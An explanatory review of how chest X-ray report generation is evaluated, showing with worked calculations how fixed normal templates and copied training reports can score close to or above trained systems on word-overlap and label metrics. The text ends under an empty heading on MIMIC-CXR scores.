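# Normal templates and copied reports that score well in chest X-ray report generation

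## How chest X-ray reports are written, generated and scored

A chest X-ray report is the text in which a radiologist tells the doctor who ordered the image what it shows. In automated report generation, a computer produces that text from the image, usually with a neural network trained on thousands of past X-rays and their reports. Researchers judge such a system mainly by comparing its text with the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, called the reference report, and take closer agreement as a sign of progress.

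Most sentences in chest X-ray reports state that some part of the chest is normal, and the wording hardly varies from patient to patient. A report produced without using the X-ray can therefore agree with many reference reports. Whether a published score reflects any reading of the image depends on what the datasets contain and what the score counts. The same details matter when developers use a score as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase.

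### The reports and the two main datasets

Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, describe a report's findings section, which holds normal and abnormal observations on such things as heart size and lung opacity, and its impression, which is a short summary. Many systems generate only the findings. Babar et al. also say that a report nearly always covers the heart, the lungs, heart-related lung problems and the bones, and very rarely records something wrong in all four. So even a sick patient's report tends to contain several normal statements.

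Some of those statements are informative. A doctor who has just put a line into a large vein near the lung wants to know whether the lung has been punctured, and the radiologist can answer with "no pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall). Radiologists call such an answer a pertinent negative. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) treats comments on absent conditions as common practice in radiology, based on how often they occur in a large hospital dataset.

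Radiologists do not all list the same normal findings, though. *SemEnrich* (2026) describes a procedure that infers which normal findings a report left out and inserts them. It altered 58.8% of the reports in that same hospital dataset, adding 1.2 sentences to each on average. The most common addition was a normal heart size, in 22.0% of reports. The exact shares are uncertain because a program inferred the omissions, but they suggest that a generated report can lose points for correctly mentioning a normal heart when the radiologist left it out.

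Most research in the field uses two public datasets. The older is the Indiana University collection, known as IU X-ray or OpenI, with 3,955 reports and 7,470 images. It has no official test set, so research groups choose their own. Some groups also use only the findings as the target text, while others add the impression, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

MIMIC-CXR is far larger. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images in 227,835 studies, where a study is all the images that belong to one report. The dataset covers patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, and includes every chest X-ray they had in those years. A third of the images come from portable machines. The radiologists had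 the reason for the examination and the patient's earlier images available when they dictated their reports, so a reference report can contain comparisons that no system could make from a single new X-ray.

### What "mostly normal" means in each dataset

A dataset can be called mostly normal because most patients had nothing wrong or because most sentences describe normal findings. Babar and colleagues put the share of normal reports in IU X-ray at about 70%, but the dataset's own tags give a much lower share. Shin, Roberts and colleagues, who include the dataset's creator, counted 2,696 normal images out of 7,284 (37%) in *Learning to Read Chest X-Rays* (2016). *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (2024) gives 1,485 normal studies out of 3,955 (38%), and *RTEX* (Kougia, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives 39% among the 2,790 examinations that had two images and a findings section. Shin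 and colleagues also report 71%, but only within the subset left after they kept 17 simple annotation patterns. The 70% figure may come from a similar selection.

Most IU X-ray studies carry at least one abnormal tag. Many of these tags mark minor findings, such as old calcified granulomas or wear in the spine. In one example from Shin and colleagues, the patient has a small area of collapsed lung and a calcification, but the impression still reads "No active disease." Even when a patient has an abnormality, most of the report's text describes normal findings. *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (Pino, Parra and colleagues, 2020) estimates that about 76% of the dataset's sentences describe no abnormality.

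Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran two labelling programs over the MIMIC-CXR reports, which labelled 75,163 studies (33.0%) "No Finding". The programs read the impression in the 83.2% of reports that had one, not the findings text that most systems generate. A radiologist also checked 687 reports by hand, and the "No Finding" label was correct for only 38.2% of the reports that received it. That sample was deliberately rich in disease and included just 30 truly normal reports, so precision across the whole dataset is presumably better. Even so, the true share of entirely normal studies may well be below a third.

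Filtering can make normal studies the majority. Kougia and colleagues kept only MIMIC-CXR examinations with two images and took one per patient, which left a sample that was 68% normal. The official test set has a higher share of abnormal studies than the training set because its makers sampled it to cover every disease. By their count, 89.1% of test studies have a finding, compared with 76.5% of training studies. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* also found that statements of absence are much rarer in the test reports, often at half the training rate, with pneumothorax the only exception. A fixed normal text should therefore do somewhat worse on the official test set than on the whole dataset.

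MIMIC-CXR reports are repetitive because radiologists list normal findings even when a study is abnormal. In *Learning Visual-Semantic Embeddings for Reporting Abnormal Findings on Chest X-rays*, Ni, Hsu and colleagues (2020) include a study of a patient with suspected pneumonia. Of the seven sentences in its findings section, one describes the opacity behind the heart, one mentions surgical clips, and five describe the heart, the vessels, the right lung and so on as normal. A network trained on complete reports produced only normal statements for this X-ray, including "no evidence of pneumonia".

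The same paper shows how much those sentences raise the score. Ni and colleagues trained one type of network twice on the same images, all from studies with at least one abnormal finding, once with the complete reports as targets and once with only the abnormal sentences. The network trained on complete reports scored 0.096 on BLEU-4, a common word-overlap score, and the one trained on abnormal sentences scored 0.019, each measured against its own kind of target. Yet the network trained on abnormal sentences recovered slightly more of the diseases, with an average recall of 0.157 against 0.135, and was right more often when it named one.

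*Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) found that 14,596 reports in a MIMIC-CXR training set, 11.9% of the total, had findings text identical to that of another report. The most frequent duplicates were all normal. In Kougia and colleagues' sample, the most common normal text appeared in 53 examinations and the most common abnormal text in 4.

### From image to text

Most systems have an encoder, which turns the X-ray into numbers that summarise its visual features, and a decoder, which writes the report. The decoder writes one word at a time, choosing each based on the image features and the words already written. In systems from 2019 to 2021, the encoder was usually a convolutional neural network and the decoder a recurrent one, often with an attention mechanism that let the decoder weight different regions of the image as it wrote. Newer systems have the same two parts, but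 larger. For example, MAIRA-2 passes the output of an image encoder through a small connecting network into a language model with seven billion parameters.

Training adjusts the network so that it assigns high probability to the words of the reference report. The quantity to minimise is

loss = − Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, image),

summed over all word positions t. Two features of this sum favour normal text. Every word counts the same, and most words belong to normal sentences. And in a stock phrase the earlier words nearly settle the next one: after "no pleural effusion or" the decoder can predict "pneumothorax" without any help from the image. A network can therefore bring the loss down a long way by learning the phrases alone.

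*Addressing Data Bias Problems for Chest X-ray Image Report Generation* (Harzig, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows how unevenly sentences are distributed in IU X-ray. "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" occurs 947 times and "the lungs are clear" 698 times, while 6,290 of the 8,022 distinct sentences occur only once or twice. Most abnormal sentences are among these rare ones, so a decoder that always picks the most likely continuation is unlikely to produce them.

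### Scores for shared wording

BLEU, the most common word-overlap metric, comes from machine translation. For each length k from 1 to K it takes all sequences of k words in the generated reports and computes the share pₖ that also occur in the matching reference report, counting a repeated phrase no more often than the reference contains it. BLEU-K is the geometric mean of these shares times a brevity penalty:

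BLEU-K = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K), with BP = min(1, exp(1 − n_R/n_C)).

Here n_R is the total length of the references and n_C is the total length of the generated texts. The penalty stops a system from scoring well by generating only a few words that are likely to match. The geometric mean is zero if any share is zero, so BLEU-4 rewards runs of four matching words. Stock sentences produce many of these runs.

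If the reference reads "there is a pleural effusion" and the system writes "there is no pleural effusion", four of the five words and two of the four adjacent word pairs match. BLEU-2 is then √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 even though the generated sentence denies the disease, because BLEU does not account for negation or for which words matter.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Precision P is the length of this series divided by the length of the generated text, and recall R is its length divided by the length of the reference. The score combines them as (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P), usually with β = 1.2, which gives recall more weight. In the example, the shared series is "there is pleural effusion", so P, R and the score are all 0.8. METEOR, a third metric of this family, matches single words, weights recall more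 heavily and lowers the score when the matches are scattered. Like ROUGE-L, it gives no extra weight to the word "no".

CIDEr is designed to discount common phrases. It represents each report as a list of its phrases of one to four words, each weighted by how often it occurs in that report and by the logarithm of (number of reports ÷ number of reports containing the phrase). The score is the cosine similarity between the lists for the generated and reference reports, averaged over the phrase lengths. A phrase found in every report gets a logarithmic weight of log 1 = 0, a phrase found in half of them gets 0.69, and a phrase found in a thousandth of them gets 6.9. Because this weight is applied in both lists, a match on the rarest of these phrases adds about a hundred times as much to the dot product as a match on the phrase found in half the reports. The usual variant, CIDEr-D, adds a penalty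 for unequal length and multiplies the score by ten.

This makes it harder for a stock text to score well on CIDEr, but rarity of wording is a poor measure of clinical importance. An unusual way of saying that the heart is normal raises the score as much as an unusual disease does. CIDEr values are also hard to compare between papers. For the same captioning model, Babar and colleagues obtained a CIDEr-D of 0.396 where an earlier paper had reported 1.276. The other scores agreed, and they could not explain the gap.

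### Scores for disease labels

A label metric checks whether both reports name the same diseases, regardless of wording. The CheXpert labeller, a rule-based program, searches a report for mentions of 14 categories, uses the surrounding words to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label per category. Thirteen categories are diseases, other abnormalities or support devices such as tubes and pacemakers; the fourteenth is "No Finding". CheXpert accuracy is the share of labels on which the generated and reference reports agree. It does not measure side, size, severity or anything outside the 14 categories. The labeller also makes mistakes. In the manual check by Johnson and colleagues, it detected mentions of pleural effusion almost perfectly (an F1 of 0.973, where 1 is perfect) but detected mentions of an enlarged cardiomediastinum badly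 (0.462).

The larger trouble with accuracy is arithmetical. Take five invented patients and four findings, with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

| Patient | Effusion | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prevalence | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A report that denies all four findings for every patient is right in 15 of 20 cells, an accuracy of 75%. The mean prevalence is 25%. Accuracy and mean prevalence always add up to 100% for such a report, because it is wrong about a finding exactly as often as the finding occurs. Its recall, the share of true cases it detects, is zero in every column. It also cannot tell patients apart. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this ability as the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher score than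 one without it, counting a tie as half. When all patients get the same answer, every comparison is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Pino and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.915 and an AUC of 0.500 for a fixed normal report on IU X-ray.

The same calculation applies to MIMIC-CXR. In the label table of Johnson and colleagues, the 13 categories other than "No Finding" are each positive in 0.9% to 28.8% of studies, with a mean of 11.3%. All-negative reports would therefore be 88.7% accurate on average, or 86.4% if uncertain mentions count as positive. Including the fourteenth category lowers the first figure to 84.7%, because the labeller would mark every such report "No Finding", which is correct for only a third of studies. Accuracies in the high eighties should be compared with these baselines.

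F1 gives no credit for correct negatives. For a single finding it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of cases correctly reported, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Most recent papers compute it with CheXbert, a labeller that is built on a language model and covers the same 14 categories. To combine the findings into one number, macro averaging takes the mean of their F1 scores, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Micro averaging pools the cases before computing F1, so common findings dominate. Suppose a system detects both effusions in the invented table and nothing else. Its F1 is 1 for effusion and 0 for the other three findings, so its macro F1 is 0.25. Pooling the cases gives two hits, no false alarms and three misses, so its micro F1 is 4/7, or 0.57.

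Papers also differ in which categories they average over. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, some use all 14 and others use five common ones: collapsed lung tissue, enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. A fixed normal report scores zero when only those five are used. When all 14 are used, it gets credit for "No Finding", so at the MIMIC-CXR frequencies above it has a macro F1 of about 0.04 and a micro F1 of about 0.24 despite detecting no disease. CheXbert F1 shares the other limits of CheXpert accuracy, including that it doesn't measure location or severity.

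### Scores for findings and errors

RadGraph-F1 covers more than a fixed list of diseases. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the original version, in which a program converts each report into a graph. The nodes are anatomical parts and observations, and the edges are the relations between them, such as an opacity located in the left lower lobe. The metric counts the nodes that match in text and type and the edges that match in endpoints and type, computes an F1 for each, and averages the two. It accounts for negation because the node types record whether an observation is present, absent or uncertain. But it doesn't weight matches by clinical importance, so a shared remark about normal bones counts as much as one about a collapsed lung.

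*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* puts typical scores for current systems between 0.15 and 0.49, and argues that even a faithful report could not reach 1.0 because the program that builds the graphs makes errors. This limit applies only to correct reports worded differently from the reference, since an exact copy would produce the same graph and score 1.0. The metric therefore still favours familiar phrasing to some degree.

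RadCliQ is a weighted sum of four other scores: BLEU, RadGraph-F1, the similarity between CheXbert's internal representations of the two reports, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words with similar meanings. Its developers fitted the weights to predict the number of errors that radiologists had marked in generated reports, so in its original form a lower score is better. The score doesn't show which errors a report contains, and it misses any error that all four component scores miss.

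GREEN is a metric that uses a language model with seven billion parameters to list the findings both reports share and sort the discrepancies into significant errors, which would change a patient's care or follow-up, and insignificant ones. The score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. Insignificant errors don't affect the score, and every significant error counts equally, whether it concerns a small effusion or a tension pneumothorax that needs treatment within minutes. Shared normal statements also raise the score when the model counts them as matched findings. CRIMSON and RadMatch are newer metrics that also use a language model to identify errors.

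Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, tested how well such scores agree with expert judgement. Radiologists marked the errors in 624 candidate texts, three for each of 208 studies. The researchers then computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, between each metric and the number of significant errors, so a good metric should have a negative τ. GREEN did best, at −0.183, and RadCliQ was next among the metrics described here, at −0.107. BLEU, ROUGE and RadGraph-F1 showed no reliable relation, and CheXbert's correlation was slightly positive, at +0.074. BLEU did better when candidates were compared only with others for the same study, reaching −0.153, close to GREEN's −0.195. All of these correlations are weak, and they disagree with earlier work, summarised in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, that had found RadGraph-F1 the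 best single metric.

### Three shortcuts to a high score

The crudest way to exploit all this is a normal template, a fixed report that states only normal findings and is used for every patient. Pino and colleagues built theirs from some of the most common normal sentences in IU X-ray. Another option is to search the training reports for the single text that scores best on a chosen metric. Both are image-blind baselines, meaning that their output does not depend on the X-ray. Some papers call them "unconditioned". They are not proposed for hospital use, but a system has to beat their scores before its developers can claim that it reads images.

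The next shortcut is to copy a report from the training set. In the method Kougia and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the new examination and every training examination into vectors. The system then finds the training examination whose vector is closest in direction to the new one and returns its report unchanged. Unlike a report drawn at random from the training set, this nearest-neighbour report depends on the image, and it may well include a finding the new patient has. But because it was written about another patient, it can describe the wrong side or a pacemaker the new patient does not have, and still contain all the usual normal sentences.

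A trained model can also drift towards either of these without anyone intending it. Harzig and colleagues tracked the BLEU-4 score of one of their networks during training on IU X-ray, along with the number of different sentences it produced. After 5,838 training steps, the network wrote the same paragraph for every image in the validation set, yet its BLEU-4 was higher than after 73,809 steps, when its output was more varied. The usual practice of keeping the best-scoring version would have selected the network while it was still repeating a template, so they also required a version to open its reports with at least four different sentences across the validation set.

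## One fixed normal report against trained systems

Harzig and colleagues' network ended up generating the same paragraph for every patient. Pino and colleagues deliberately wrote such a paragraph, used it as the report for every patient in an IU X-ray test set, and compared its scores with those of four published systems.

They wrote the text by hand and did not search for the highest-scoring wording, so a stronger fixed report probably exists. A year later, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically Correct Report Generation from Chest X-rays using Templates*, printed the full text of a fixed report for the same dataset. Its six short sentences describe the heart, the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and the lungs as normal and report no airspace disease. They also rule out pleural effusion and pneumothorax twice, in a different order each time. Radiologists write the pair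 in either order, so including both makes it more likely that a run of several words will match.

The published systems work in different ways. *Knowledge-driven Encode, Retrieve, Paraphrase for Medical Image Report Generation* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2019) introduced KERP, which predicts abnormalities from the image, retrieves stock sentences that fit them, and rewrites those sentences with a trained network. In *Improved Disease Classification in Chest X-Rays with Transferred Features from Report Generation*, Xue and Huang (2019) built a report generator and reused its features to classify diseases. In *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) trained a network that chooses a topic for each sentence before writing it. They also rebuilt TieNet, a 2018 system whose code was not public, and the TieNet scores below come from their version.

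Pino and colleagues added two encoder-decoder networks of their own and several other weak baselines. One baseline copied a random training report, and another listed the 50 most common words of the training set in random order.

| Source of the report | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed normal report | 0.455 | 0.165 | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.915 | 0.500 |
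| KERP | 0.482 | 0.162 | 0.339 | 0.280 | – | – |
| Xue and Huang | 0.477 | 0.189 | 0.380 | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.369 | 0.115 | 0.359 | 1.490 | 0.916 | – |
| TieNet (rebuilt) | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.311 | 1.335 | 0.902 | – |
| Own network, no attention | 0.379 | 0.117 | 0.338 | 0.284 | 0.912 | 0.505 |
| Own network, attention | 0.361 | 0.106 | 0.314 | 0.187 | 0.918 | 0.508 |
| Random training report | 0.362 | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.112 | 0.894 | 0.508 |
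| 50 common words, shuffled | 0.375 | 0.000 | 0.224 | 0.075 | 0.835 | 0.509 |

Only Xue and Huang's system beats the fixed report on every word-overlap score available for it. KERP scores higher than the fixed report on BLEU-1 and slightly lower on BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and CIDEr. Liu and colleagues' system scores much lower than the fixed report on BLEU, matches it on ROUGE-L and scores much higher on CIDEr. Even the shuffled words have a higher BLEU-1 than Liu and colleagues' system, although their BLEU-4 is zero.

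The fairest comparison is with the two networks that Pino and colleagues trained themselves, because they were scored on the same test set with the same code as the fixed report. The fixed report beat both on every word-overlap score. The networks' AUCs of 0.505 and 0.508 were no better than the 0.508 for a random patient's report, so their text carried almost no information about which patients had which disease.

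Accuracy does not show this, because the fixed report's 0.915 is within 0.003 of both networks and of Liu and colleagues' system, and above TieNet's score. Liu and colleagues' own paper included a similar check, in which declaring every patient in their IU X-ray split free of disease was 91.1% accurate.

Pino and colleagues left open whether the published systems read X-rays poorly or whether the scores are a poor measure of how well they do. KERP offers some evidence for the second explanation. Before it writes any text, it estimates the probability of each abnormality and disease. Li and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.686 for abnormalities and 0.726 for diseases, which is modest but clearly better than guessing. KERP therefore extracted some information from the image, yet its word-overlap scores were about the same as those of a fixed text that uses none. Nobody computed an AUC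 for its finished reports, so it is unknown how much of that information reached the reader.

### How a wrong report scores 0.676

Pino and colleagues illustrate the problem with a patient who has an enlarged heart and overinflated lungs, the latter a typical sign of chronic obstructive lung disease. A possible fixed report misses both findings. In the table, a token is a word or a full stop, and a match is a token that occurs in both texts in the same order.

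| Radiologist | Fixed report | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The cardiac silhouette is enlarged. | The cardiac silhouette is normal in size and configuration. | 5 |
| The lungs are hyperexpanded with flattening of the bilateral hemidiaphragms. | The lungs are clear. | 4 |
| No pneumothorax or pleural effusion. | No pneumothorax or pleural effusion. | 6 |

The fixed report has 21 tokens and the radiologist's has 23, and 15 match. Precision is therefore 15/21 = 0.714 and recall is 15/23 = 0.652. With β = 1.2,

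ROUGE-L = 2.44 × 0.714 × 0.652 / (0.652 + 1.44 × 0.714) = 0.676.

Nine of the 15 matches come from the two clinically wrong sentences. They match because radiologists start a sentence about the heart in much the same way whether or not the heart is normal, and only the last word or two give the diagnosis.

For BLEU, the shares of matching sequences of one to four tokens are 15/21, 12/20, 9/19 and 6/18. The fixed report has 21 tokens and the reference has 23, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 23/21) = 0.909. BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 are then 0.649, 0.595, 0.534 and 0.464, with a mean of 0.56. Both results agree with the values Pino and colleagues give.

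This agreement depends on counting the full stops. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes an evaluation server for ordinary image captions that removes punctuation before scoring. Without the full stops, the same two texts get a ROUGE-L of 0.626 and a mean BLEU of 0.49. The effect will vary between reports, but here the change in ROUGE-L is more than twice the 0.018 difference between KERP and the fixed report.

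Word-overlap metrics can also rank reports in the wrong order. In the 2021 paper, Pino and colleagues scored three short texts against a reference that describes a mildly enlarged heart and a small pneumothorax on the right. A text that denied both findings had a mean BLEU of 0.493 and a ROUGE-L of 0.715. A text that reported the enlarged heart but denied the pneumothorax scored 0.146 and 0.464. The only text that reported both findings, as "mild cardiomegaly" and a pneumothorax on the right, scored lowest, at 0.075 and 0.289, because it used different words from the reference.

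### Why CIDEr separates some systems and not others

The fixed report looks weak on only one word-overlap metric in the main comparison, CIDEr, where it scores 0.293 against 1.490 for Liu and colleagues' system. This is partly because CIDEr weights phrases by rarity, and nearly all of the fixed report's matches are on common phrases, which count for little.

KERP's CIDEr of 0.280 shows that training on images does not guarantee a high score. Li and colleagues also tested KERP without its final rewriting step, so that it output the retrieved sentences unchanged. CIDEr rose to 0.318, while BLEU-1 fell from 0.482 to 0.455. They explained that rewriting makes the sentences more common, so they match more words but fewer distinctive phrases. They also inferred from the higher CIDEr that the unrewritten version detected more of the important findings. That is plausible, but CIDEr can't distinguish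 a rare disease from rare phrasing. Li and colleagues also lengthened KERP's reports in post-processing, reasoning that most reports describe normal cases. If this step mainly added normal sentences, it made the output even more like a fixed report.

The other part of the reason is that the two CIDEr values are probably not on the same scale. A network that Liu and colleagues trained to write reports without seeing any image scored 0.747 on their IU X-ray split. Copying the report of the most similar training image scored 0.728 in their experiment and 0.230 in Pino and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues' copies had the higher CIDEr even though they did worse on BLEU-1 (0.232 against 0.383) and ROUGE-L (0.201 against 0.288), so the calculation itself must differ somewhere, perhaps in the collection of reports used to decide which phrases are rare. Liu and colleagues also report a CIDEr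 of 1.276 for a standard captioning model, the figure that Babar and colleagues could not reproduce.

The 1.490 is therefore about twice the baseline, not five times, when the baseline is the image-blind network in the same paper. That is still a clear gap, but CIDEr was this version's only reward in reinforcement learning, and its accuracy of 0.916 was only half a percentage point above that of calling everyone healthy.

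Pino and colleagues copied the scores of all four published systems from earlier papers, which affects more than the CIDEr comparison. Those papers tested their systems on different patients and prepared the reports differently. Li and colleagues kept a vocabulary of 1,185 words, while Liu and colleagues kept 948, used only reports with a findings section, and replaced rarer words with a single "unknown" token. Liu and colleagues also deleted repeated sentences from the generated reports, which made them more readable but slightly lowered their word-overlap scores. Given these differences, a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is weak evidence that one system is better than another, and the comparison can't establish that the fixed report beats KERP or loses to Xue and Huang's system. It does show that a text written without any image can score close to the published systems. The stronger result, that a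 fixed report can outscore a trained network, rests on the two networks that Pino and colleagues trained and tested under the same conditions.

### Fixed sentences chosen from the image

Templates can also vary by patient. In 2021, Pino and colleagues proposed CNN-TRG, a system with no text-generating network. A convolutional network classifies each of 13 abnormalities (the CheXpert categories except "No Finding") as present or absent in the frontal X-ray. For each one, the system picks a fixed sentence, such as "Heart size is normal" or "The heart is enlarged", and joins the sentences into a report.

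Pino and colleagues wrote two sets of sentences. The first has a short statement for each abnormality. The second replaces several of these with a common sentence from the dataset when the predictions allow it. For example, if all nine lung abnormalities are predicted absent, the IU X-ray version uses "The lungs are clear." The two sets express the same 13 decisions. They were compared with a fixed normal report and with a conventional decoder that generated reports word by word from the same image network. In the table, BLEU is the mean of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, and F1 is the macro average over the 14 CheXpert categories.

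| Method | IU X-ray BLEU | IU X-ray CIDEr-D | IU X-ray F1 | MIMIC-CXR BLEU | MIMIC-CXR CIDEr-D | MIMIC-CXR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed normal report | 0.297 | 0.307 | 0.038 | 0.137 | 0.059 | 0.021 |
| CNN-TRG, short sentences | 0.167 | 0.030 | 0.239 | 0.080 | 0.026 | 0.428 |
| CNN-TRG, common sentences | 0.273 | 0.249 | 0.239 | 0.094 | 0.238 | 0.428 |
| Word-by-word decoder | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.140 | 0.103 | 0.479 | 0.308 |

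On IU X-ray, the fixed report has the best BLEU and CIDEr-D of the four compared, but by far the worst F1. Its F1 of 0.038 comes entirely from the "No Finding" label. On MIMIC-CXR, where fewer test studies are normal, its F1 is 0.021.

The two versions of CNN-TRG show the weakness of CIDEr-D especially clearly. Switching to common sentences raised CIDEr-D about eightfold on IU X-ray and ninefold on MIMIC-CXR, with no change in F1. Some of the new MIMIC-CXR sentences are also less trustworthy. When the network predicts an enlarged heart, effusion, oedema, collapsed lung tissue and a support device together, the common sentence says that the devices are unchanged since an earlier study and that the effusions are on both sides. The network was not given an earlier study, and its yes-or-no answers don't specify a side. F1 doesn't detect these invented details because the disease labels remain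 correct.

CNN-TRG and the word-by-word decoder used the same image network, and Pino and colleagues kept its weights fixed while they trained the decoder. On MIMIC-CXR, average precision was almost equal, at 0.381 for CNN-TRG and 0.378 for the decoder, but recall was 0.531 for CNN-TRG and 0.297 for the decoder. For fractures, CNN-TRG's F1 was 0.159 and the decoder's was zero. The decoder therefore seems to have failed to report much of what the image network could detect. Some of the difference may come from tuning, since Pino and colleagues set CNN-TRG's threshold for each abnormality to maximise F1 on the validation set.

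The evaluation also favoured CNN-TRG because its network was trained on CheXpert labels, its sentences cover exactly the CheXpert abnormalities, and the CheXpert labeller did the scoring. Its reports cannot include findings outside that list, or describe size, side or severity. In one example, it correctly reports an enlarged heart but omits a raised left diaphragm that the radiologist mentioned. Its average precision of 0.381 also means that false alarms are frequent.

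Pino and colleagues used a second clinical metric, MIRQI, which covers 20 abnormalities and attributes such as location and size. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report gets an F1 of 0.163, far below the decoder (0.644) and CNN-TRG (about 0.67). On IU X-ray, the fixed report gets 0.469, the decoder 0.484 and CNN-TRG 0.529. Even a clinical metric can therefore give a fixed report almost the same score as a trained network when the dataset has few abnormalities.

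### A normal report with abnormal parts replaced

*Replace and Report* (Kale, Bhattacharyya and Jadhav, 2023) starts with a complete normal report of 23 sentences and replaces only those that don't fit the X-ray. A convolutional network first assigns tags to the X-ray, such as "cardiomegaly", and a language model turns the tags into a short description of the abnormal findings. A text classifier then selects the normal sentences that this description contradicts, and a simple program replaces them. For instance, a description of an enlarged heart replaces the sentence that calls the heart size normal. If the tags indicate a normal X-ray, the template is used unchanged. Unlike CNN-TRG, the method can express details such as the size of a nodule, but the language model receives only the tags and may invent these details.

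The full reports scored very high on word overlap. On IU X-ray, BLEU-1 was 0.775 and ROUGE-L was 0.817; on MIMIC-CXR, both were 0.833. Kale and colleagues built the reference reports by inserting the abnormal sentences from each radiologist's report into the same 23-sentence template, rather than using the radiologists' original reports. Every normal sentence that remained in both texts therefore matched word for word.

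The template contains 90 words, six of them in the sentence on heart size. Suppose the reference replaces only that sentence, with "The heart is mildly enlarged." The unchanged template would still share its other 84 words with the reference and score a BLEU-1 of at least 0.93, even though it would report a normal heart size and so miss the patient's only abnormality. Kale and colleagues did not report a score for the unchanged template, so their full-report scores have no baseline. They also compare their BLEU-1 of 0.775 with CNN-TRG's 0.273, which is not valid because the 0.273 is a mean of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 measured against radiologists' own reports.

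The scores for the abnormal descriptions alone are a better measure of the method, since the references here were sentences that radiologists had written. BLEU-4 for these descriptions was 0.180 on IU X-ray and 0.163 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.627 and 0.785 for the full reports. Their ROUGE-L was 0.567 and 0.348. Clinical F1, which Kale and colleagues computed with MIRQI, was higher for the descriptions (0.889 and 0.765) than for the full reports (0.648 and 0.606). The 0.889 is surprisingly high given that the tagging network's F1 on IU X-ray was 0.61. MIRQI has far fewer categories than the 189 tags, and every X-ray tagged as normal gets the same stock description, so these cases may have lifted the average.

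A radiologist also judged 500 of the generated IU X-ray reports, rating 78% as accurate, 12% as missing details and 10% as misleading. Nearly all of the 183 reports for normal X-rays were rated accurate, but only about 63% of the 317 for abnormal ones were. The unchanged template would presumably have been accurate only for the normal X-rays, about 37% of the total. CDGPT2, an earlier system that writes the whole report with a language model, produced accurate reports for 36.5% of abnormal X-rays in a similar assessment, though its 500 cases had a somewhat different mix of normal and abnormal.

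## The best-scoring single report and the shuffled-report test

Pino and colleagues wrote their fixed report by hand. For each of several metrics, Babar and colleagues instead searched for the one report that scores best when every patient receives it. They also tested trained networks by assigning each generated report to a different patient and scoring it again. The score should fall if the network's reports depend on the X-ray and the metric can detect this.

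### How to find one report for everyone

Let R be the set of training reports and s the metric. If s(c, R) is the score of a text c when it serves as the report for every patient in R, the best single report is

c*(s, R) = argmax s(c, R), over all texts c in C,

where C is the set of texts under consideration and includes at least the training reports. Nobody can search all possible texts, because their number grows exponentially with length. The cleaned IU X-ray reports contain 1,933 different words, so there are about 10¹⁰⁵ sequences of 32 words, the average length of the reports that two of the trained networks wrote.

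Babar and colleagues therefore used two approximations. The simpler one selects the existing training report with the best score. Comparing every report with every other would take about 20 billion comparisons for the training part of MIMIC-CXR, but they avoided most of this work by counting in advance. For BLEU, they tabulated how often each short word sequence occurs in the dataset, then scored each candidate by looking up its sequences. CIDEr-D needs a similar table with rarity weights, plus a separate calculation for each report length because of its length penalty. For CheXpert accuracy, they ran the labeller over all reports once and counted the positives and negatives. METEOR and ROUGE-L depend on the order of the matching words, which these tables don't capture, so Babar and colleagues selected reports only for BLEU-4, CIDEr-D and accuracy. The accuracy search tends to select a normal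 report, because almost every disease is absent in most patients.

The other approximation builds a new text to suit BLEU-1 and BLEU-2. The text is as long as the average training report, which avoids the brevity penalty. The algorithm adds one word at a time, choosing the word that the most training reports contain more times than the text does so far. For example, it adds a second "the" when the number of reports containing "the" at least twice exceeds the number containing any word still missing from the text. Because BLEU-1 ignores word order, this produces the best possible set of words for that length. To order the words, the algorithm then goes through the two-word sequences in the training reports, starting with the most common. It joins two fragments whenever one ends with the first word of the pair and the other begins with the second.

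For example, three invented training reports might read "the heart is normal the lungs are clear", "heart size is normal the lungs are clear" and "the heart is enlarged the lungs are clear". All three contain "the", "heart", "is", "lungs", "are" and "clear", and two contain "normal" and a second "the". These eight words make up the text, and "enlarged" is left out because it occurs in only one report. Joining the common pairs gives "the heart is normal the lungs are clear". Its BLEU-1 over the three patients is 22/24 = 0.92, although one of them has an enlarged heart. The pieces fit together here because the reports are short. On the real datasets, the joined fragments were ungrammatical and meaningless.

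### Scores on MIMIC-CXR

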